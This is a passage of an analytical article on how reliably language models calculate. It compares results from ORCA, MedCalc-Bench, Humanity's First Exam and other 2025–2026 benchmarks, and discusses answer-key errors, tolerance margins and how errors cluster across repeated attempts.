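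The two accounts of the method also differ. Omni Calculator says it scored each system's first answer and gave no second chance, but according to the paper, the researchers prompted a model once more when its answer had too few decimals. Omni Calculator also has a commercial interest in the result, since its report advises readers to check an AI's numbers with a proper calculator. The advice is sound, but the company chose the questions, the answer key and how strictly to mark the answers.

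### Reasoning settings and a second round

ORCA doesn't compare models with and without reasoning. The researchers used each chat service as they found it, so a score may reflect long reasoning, short reasoning or none. ChatGPT-5 scored 49.4% on ORCA, while GPT-5 at medium effort scored 97% on basic arithmetic in tests by Srivastava and colleagues. The questions in the two studies are very different, and the models may be too, since ChatGPT also has a non-reasoning model. Grok 4, a reasoning model, scored well on ORCA, but that alone can't show that reasoning was the cause.

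Omni Calculator repeated the test on four newer systems in early 2026. The Daily Perspective's *AI Still Can't Add Up* (2026), an AI-written article that draws on a report in The Register, gives scores of 72.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, 60.2% for Grok 4.1, 55.2% for a later release of DeepSeek V3.2 and 54.0% for ChatGPT 5.2. Grok's score had fallen by 2.6 points, while the other three had risen. These figures are second-hand, and newer models have since replaced all four systems.

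Calculation errors rose to 39.8% of all errors in the second round, and rounding errors fell to 25.8%. The ORCA team concluded that models had become better at making answers look right while their arithmetic remained unreliable. Converting these shares into rates shows that calculation errors affected about 15% or 16% of answers in both rounds, while rounding errors fell from about 16% to 10%. Calculation errors made up a larger share mainly because there were fewer rounding errors, though the second round also left out Claude, the weakest system in the first.

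The team also asked the same questions twice. When an answer was wrong, Gemini 3 Flash gave a different one the second time in 46.1% of cases, ChatGPT in 65.2% and DeepSeek in 68.8%. A slip in a long multiplication would seldom produce the same wrong answer twice, so many of the repeated answers probably come from consistently using the same formula or assumption. Some may be disagreements with the answer key, like the one over the savings plan.

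### Sums and averages over a run of years

*Evaluating LLMs' Ability to Understand Numerical Time Series for Text Generation* (Arai, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing reasoning and standard models. It sets 18 tasks on 2,360 series of yearly figures, on subjects such as crime rates and national debt. Some tasks only require finding a value, such as the maximum, while others require calculation over the whole series or a stated range of years.

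The models received a prompt with five worked examples and an instruction to reply with only a number. The standard models therefore had to answer in a single pass, but o1 could reason privately first. For calculations, answers within 5% of the true value counted as correct. The table gives accuracy for o1, GPT-4o and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B.

| Task | GPT-4o (standard) | o1 (reasoning) | Llama 3.1 70B, base | Llama 3.1 70B, tuned |
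|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest value | 100% | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Largest value in a range of years | 76% | 97% | 43% | 60% |
| Sum | 50% | 100% | 47% | 14% |
| Sum over a range of years | 48% | 90% | 32% | 21% |
| Average | 74% | 100% | 61% | 25% |
| Average over a range of years | 30% | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Next value by linear regression | 26% | 56% | 27% | 27% |

o1 was far ahead on nearly everything that takes several steps. That lead can't be credited to training alone, since only o1 could work before replying. GPT-4o's 50% on sums measures its single-pass arithmetic.

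The R1 student built on Llama 3.1 8B gave mixed results compared with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 73% against 34% on finding the largest value in a range, and 48% against 24% on sums over a range. But it scored lower on comparing the values of two years, 35% against 56%. In one example, the student listed the right years and values, starting with 1.70, and then named 0.76 as the largest.

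o1 averaged whole series without error and summed ranges correctly 90% of the time, so it should be able to average a range. Yet it did so correctly only 23% of the time, and no model exceeded 31%. Arai and colleagues found that the R1 student picked the wrong years in all 20 failures they examined, and suggest that having to count the values makes the task harder. Counting can't explain o1's score, because averaging a whole series requires it too. A mismatch between the question and the reference answer seems more likely.

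The scores also depend heavily on the 5% margin. With no tolerance, o1's score fell from 100% to 12% on averages and from 100% to 60% on sums, while GPT-4o got 0% and 3%. With a 1% tolerance, o1 scored 99% and 100%, so nearly all its exact-match failures were within 1% of the answer key. Some of these failures may come from the key itself, which Arai and colleagues computed in Python. In Python, 8.3 − 7.37 gives 0.9300000000000006, so if the scripts didn't round such results, a model that answered 0.93 would be marked wrong. This would also explain why o1 got only 37% of simple differences exactly right but 97% within 1%.

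Instruction tuning helped on some tasks and hurt on others. It raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy at finding the years above a threshold from 59% to 89%, but cut its accuracy on averages by more than half. The tuned model gave no badly formatted replies on averages, so formatting doesn't explain the drop. The base model may have done better because base models are well suited to continuing a pattern of examples, while tuned models have learned to give longer answers than the prompt allowed. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the paper's figures conflict. In one table tuning lowers its accuracy on averages from 52% to 32%, and in another tuning raises it from 32% to 46%.

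### Clinical formulas

MedCalc-Bench, a 2024 test, requires a model to read a patient's notes, choose among 55 clinical calculators and compute a result. The result must be within 5% of the correct value if the calculator is an equation, and must match it exactly if the calculator is a scoring rule.

In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) attributes about 30 percentage points of the benchmark's difficulty to recalling formulas and only about 5 to 13 to arithmetic. Adding each calculator's formula and rules to the prompt raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from Zhipu AI, from 51.9% to 81.5%. The arithmetic estimate is rough because it comes from comparing GLM-4.6V with a stronger model that also had search and other tools.

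Krohn-Grimberghe also found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's own calculators, several of which affected the reference answers. A misspelled name caused one score to omit the points for liver disease for every patient who had it. Another error put 0.7 in place of 0.9 in an equation for men's kidney function. For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.2 mg/dL, the correct equation gives about 69 and the faulty one about 51, so a correct answer would fall well outside the 5% margin. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) reports that audits found many of the original labels wrong, ambiguous or impossible to compute, and uses a corrected release.

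Reinforcement learning seems to help with medical calculations. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) reports that models trained this way made fewer calculation errors and fewer errors in reading values from patient notes, so better arithmetic was only part of the gain.

### Base models as a baseline

Instruction tuning can change how well a model calculates, so a standard model is not a neutral baseline. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) compared eight base models with their tuned versions on MedCalc. They measured pass@20, the share of problems a model solved at least once in 20 attempts. All the models worked step by step without examples. The table gives five of the pairs, with separate results for laboratory values, which mostly come from equations, and for diagnosis, which uses scoring rules.

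| Model | All: base | All: tuned | Laboratory: base | Laboratory: tuned | Diagnosis: base | Diagnosis: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 51.7% | 44.9% | 43.1% | 38.5% | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 76.2% | 70.1% | 61.5% | 72.2% | 96.7% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1% | 60.2% | 62.7% | 61.5% | 90.0% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.1% | 56.8% | 34.9% | 57.5% | 88.3% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.0% | 65.8% | 55.7% | 69.4% | 68.3% | 66.7% |

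The base versions of Llama 3 70B and Kimi K2 scored 6.8 and 6.1 points higher than their tuned versions. Three smaller models not in the table lost between 12 and 33 points after tuning, while Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.1 gained.

The comparison favoured the base models because their 20 attempts varied much more than the tuned models' attempts. Munjal and colleagues made each attempt by a base model begin with a different token. They sampled the tuned models at a temperature of 0.05, which raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the 20th power. Odds of 60 to 40 become more than 3,000 to 1, so the tuned models' 20 attempts must often have been nearly identical.

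Varied attempts help most when there are few possible answers. A model guessing at random among ten possible scores has an 88% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 20 tries. This may be why the base models did so well on diagnosis. On laboratory values, where a lucky guess is much less likely, three of the five tuned models in the table did clearly better than their base versions.

The tuned models also scored implausibly low on GSM8K, an easier test of grade-school problems. The tuned Kimi K2 got 67.6% without examples and 95.8% with eight, although it had 20 attempts in both cases. The tuned models had to put their working and answer into a structured data format, while a second model extracted the base models' answers from free text. Something in this set-up probably lowered the tuned models' scores for reasons unrelated to calculation.

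The study is therefore weak evidence that instruction tuning harms calculation, but it shows how much a standard model's score can depend on the prompt. The tuned Kimi K2 got 38.0% on MedCalc when asked directly and 70.1% when told to think step by step. Two of the tuned families, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3, are not standard models, because their developers also trained them to reason at length.

The choice of baseline affects how to read any lead that a reasoning model has. If B, S and R are the accuracies of a base model and of the standard and reasoning models made from it, then

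R − S = (R − B) + (B − S)

The first bracket is the gain from reasoning training over the base model, and the second is the loss from instruction tuning. In the time-series test, Llama 3.1 70B calculated the average correctly for 61% of series before instruction tuning and 25% after. A reasoning model made from the same base that also scored 61% would beat the tuned model by 36 points without calculating any better than the base. R1's lead over V3 could in principle include such a gap, but the difference between Phi-4-reasoning and Phi-4 could not, because Phi-4-reasoning started from the tuned model.

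## Getting easy questions right every time

Munjal and colleagues gave a model credit for a problem if any of its 20 attempts succeeded. Someone who asks a chatbot to split a restaurant bill asks once, so it matters more whether the model would get it right every time. Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind built Humanity's First Exam to measure this and released it on 24 November 2026. They asked 18 models each of its 544 simple questions repeatedly. The name alludes to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that test expert knowledge.

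### Families of four questions

The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The researchers sampled six answers to each question and gave the models no web search or code, so they had to do any calculation themselves.

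The scores extend pass@4 and pass^4 from single questions to families. Family pass@4 is the share of families that a model solves at least once. Family pass^4 is the share for which the model gets all four questions right on all four attempts, or 16 right answers in total.

Suppose a smaller test has 16 questions in four families, all about the change from a $20 note, and two models answer every question four times. Each model gets four of its 64 answers wrong. The first makes one mistake in each family. The second makes all four in the same family, two on one question and two on another.

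| Score | One mistake in each family | All four mistakes in one family |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single attempt | 94% | 94% |
| pass@4 | 100% | 100% |
| pass^4 | 75% | 88% |
| Family pass@4 | 100% | 100% |
| Family pass^4 | 0% | 75% |

The models are equally accurate, but only the second has families of questions that a user could safely leave to it.

### How the errors cluster

The five best models in the real test got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single attempt and solved every family at least once, but their family pass^4 averaged only 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal reports 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6% for the weakest of the 18 models.

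These scores are lower than the single-attempt figures but much higher than they would be if errors were independent. In that case, Astra's single-attempt accuracy of 97.8% would give it a score of 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, but it scored 92.4%. The same formula predicts 52% to 72% for the top five models, and even the lowest of their actual scores was higher. With independent errors, a model would need 99.5% single-attempt accuracy to match Astra.

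The errors must therefore cluster on particular questions. Six attempts at 544 questions make 3,264 answers, of which Astra got about 72 wrong. Scattered at random, those 72 mistakes would have cost it about 41 families. It lost the equivalent of about ten, which works out at roughly seven wrong answers among the 24 it gave in each. (The loss is an equivalent because 92.4% of 136 is not a whole number. Kelly and colleagues probably average over every way of choosing four of the six attempts, so that a family with one mistake keeps a third of its credit.)

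Errors also spread from one question to its variations. Astra made 72 mistakes with six attempts per question, so it got at least 12 questions wrong at least once. It lost fewer than 12 families, so some families must contain at least two of those questions. This resembles what happens when researchers change the numbers in word problems, except that here a weakness carries over to the new version along with the method.

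With 136 families, chance can move Astra's score by up to about 4.5 points either way and Carbon's by up to about 7. Models with similar scores could therefore easily swap ranks if the test were repeated with new families.

### Twelve arithmetic questions

Only three of the 136 families, or 12 questions, are plain arithmetic, which the exam defines as basic whole-number calculation, money and simple addition. Another eight families require a model to manipulate symbols by a fixed rule, which is similar to the column addition with letters that Yan and colleagues tested. A model that failed all three arithmetic families would lose only 2.2 points. A model that answered every arithmetic question correctly on all six attempts could still have an error rate of up to about 4%, even assuming its errors are independent.

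Errors in visual perception, rather than calculation, made up 73% of the wrong answers. These included misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Because visual errors can only occur on the 316 of 544 questions that have pictures, the error rate on those questions across all 18 models was at least about twice the rate on text-only questions.

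Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning at test time helped much more on text and symbolic tasks than on visual ones. A model can write out a carry or a rule and use it in the next step, but if it miscounts five mugs in an image as four, further reasoning will mostly build on the wrong count. The result is consistent with the gains that Kreitner and colleagues got from turning up reasoning on long products. Both results concern extra reasoning at test time, not reasoning training.

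### Questions chosen because a model had failed

DeepMind's researchers tried each original question four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. If all five models answer a question correctly 97% of the time, it has a 46% chance of being kept. At 99.9%, the chance is about 2%. The filter removes most of the questions that models answer reliably, so the exam's failure rates are much higher than a user would see on a random selection of easy questions. The researchers also looked for failures that would seem absurd, which favours surprising weaknesses over common ones.

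The filter may also have affected the ranking. Two of the five models came from Google (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro), two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and one from OpenAI (GPT-5.5). A question that Google's or Anthropic's models tend to get wrong therefore had twice as many chances to be included as one that OpenAI's models tend to get wrong. If new models inherit weaknesses from their predecessors, this would favour OpenAI, whose models took the top two places. The size of any effect is unknown, and Google's researchers had no reason to favour OpenAI.

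The questions are easy for people. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters got each original question right, though the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models were more accurate than that on the whole exam.

### Repeating longer tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps, on 507 business tasks with 20 attempts at each. Some models' errors were concentrated on particular tasks far more than others'. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.3% of single attempts, and it succeeded all 20 times on an estimated 46.9% of tasks. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once but only 17.6% every time. Astra was much more likely than Kimi K3 to either succeed or fail consistently on a given task.

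Clustering was weaker in *LOGIGEN* (2026), where a 32-billion-parameter model handled a shop's customer-service requests. The table compares three of these results with the independence formula.

| Test and model | Right answers or successes needed | Single attempt | All right if errors were independent | All right, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra | 16 | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
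| Business tasks, GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 58.3% | 0.002% | 46.9% |
| Customer service, LOGIGEN-32B | 4 | 81.6% | 44% | 56.1% |

Better models seem to gain more in consistency than in the range of problems they can solve. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) gives two OpenAI models, Luna and the stronger Sol, three attempts each at finding the causes of faults in computer systems. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol, but Luna solved 32% to 36% of cases on some attempts and not others, compared with 7% or 8% for Sol. With one set-up, Luna's score on a single run ranged from 62% to 76%, so relying on one run of a weak model can easily lead to the wrong ranking. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of 161 questions about scientific images, found the same pattern over three runs. Models solved similar numbers of questions at least once,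 and the top scorers stood out by solving them every time.

A model can also be consistent by repeating the same mistake. Neither pass@k nor pass^k can reveal this, so *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical judgement, adds a measure of agreement, which is the share of cases in which a model gives the same verdict on every attempt, right or wrong. Subtracting pass^k leaves the cases where the model is wrong in the same way each time. Someone who checks a calculation by asking twice will miss these errors, because the two answers match. Such repeated errors made up more than half of Gemini 3 Flash's wrong answers in the second round of the ORCA test.

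### Repeating the same calculation

*CausalDS* (2026) comes closer to repeated calculation, because some of its tasks require a numerical estimate from data. GPT-6 Astra, GLM 5.3 from Zhipu AI and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B each made ten attempts at 45 tasks. On yes-or-no tasks, Astra's pass@k and pass^k stayed close together as k grew, so repetition made little difference. For each of the other two models, the two measures were far apart by five attempts. Given several tries, these models could solve nearly as many tasks as Astra, but not dependably.

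Astra was less consistent on single-number estimates. All three models' best attempts came very close to the true value, but their worst attempts had errors about ten times larger, and a minority of attempts caused most of the large errors. Someone who ran the analysis once would usually get a good estimate and occasionally a poor one, with no way to tell which. These tasks also require choosing a statistical method, so a large error may not be an arithmetic mistake.

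No 2026 study appears to have put the same sums many times to a reasoning model and a standard model from the same base. Liu and colleagues came closest but tested only reasoning models, while Zhang and Graf tested both kinds in only three runs. A conclusive test would have to be much larger. Showing with 95% confidence that a model gets fewer than one sum in 1,000 wrong requires about 3,000 independent answers with no mistakes. Because errors cluster, those answers would have to come from many different sums, with enough repeats of each to show whether the model fails at random or always on the same ones.
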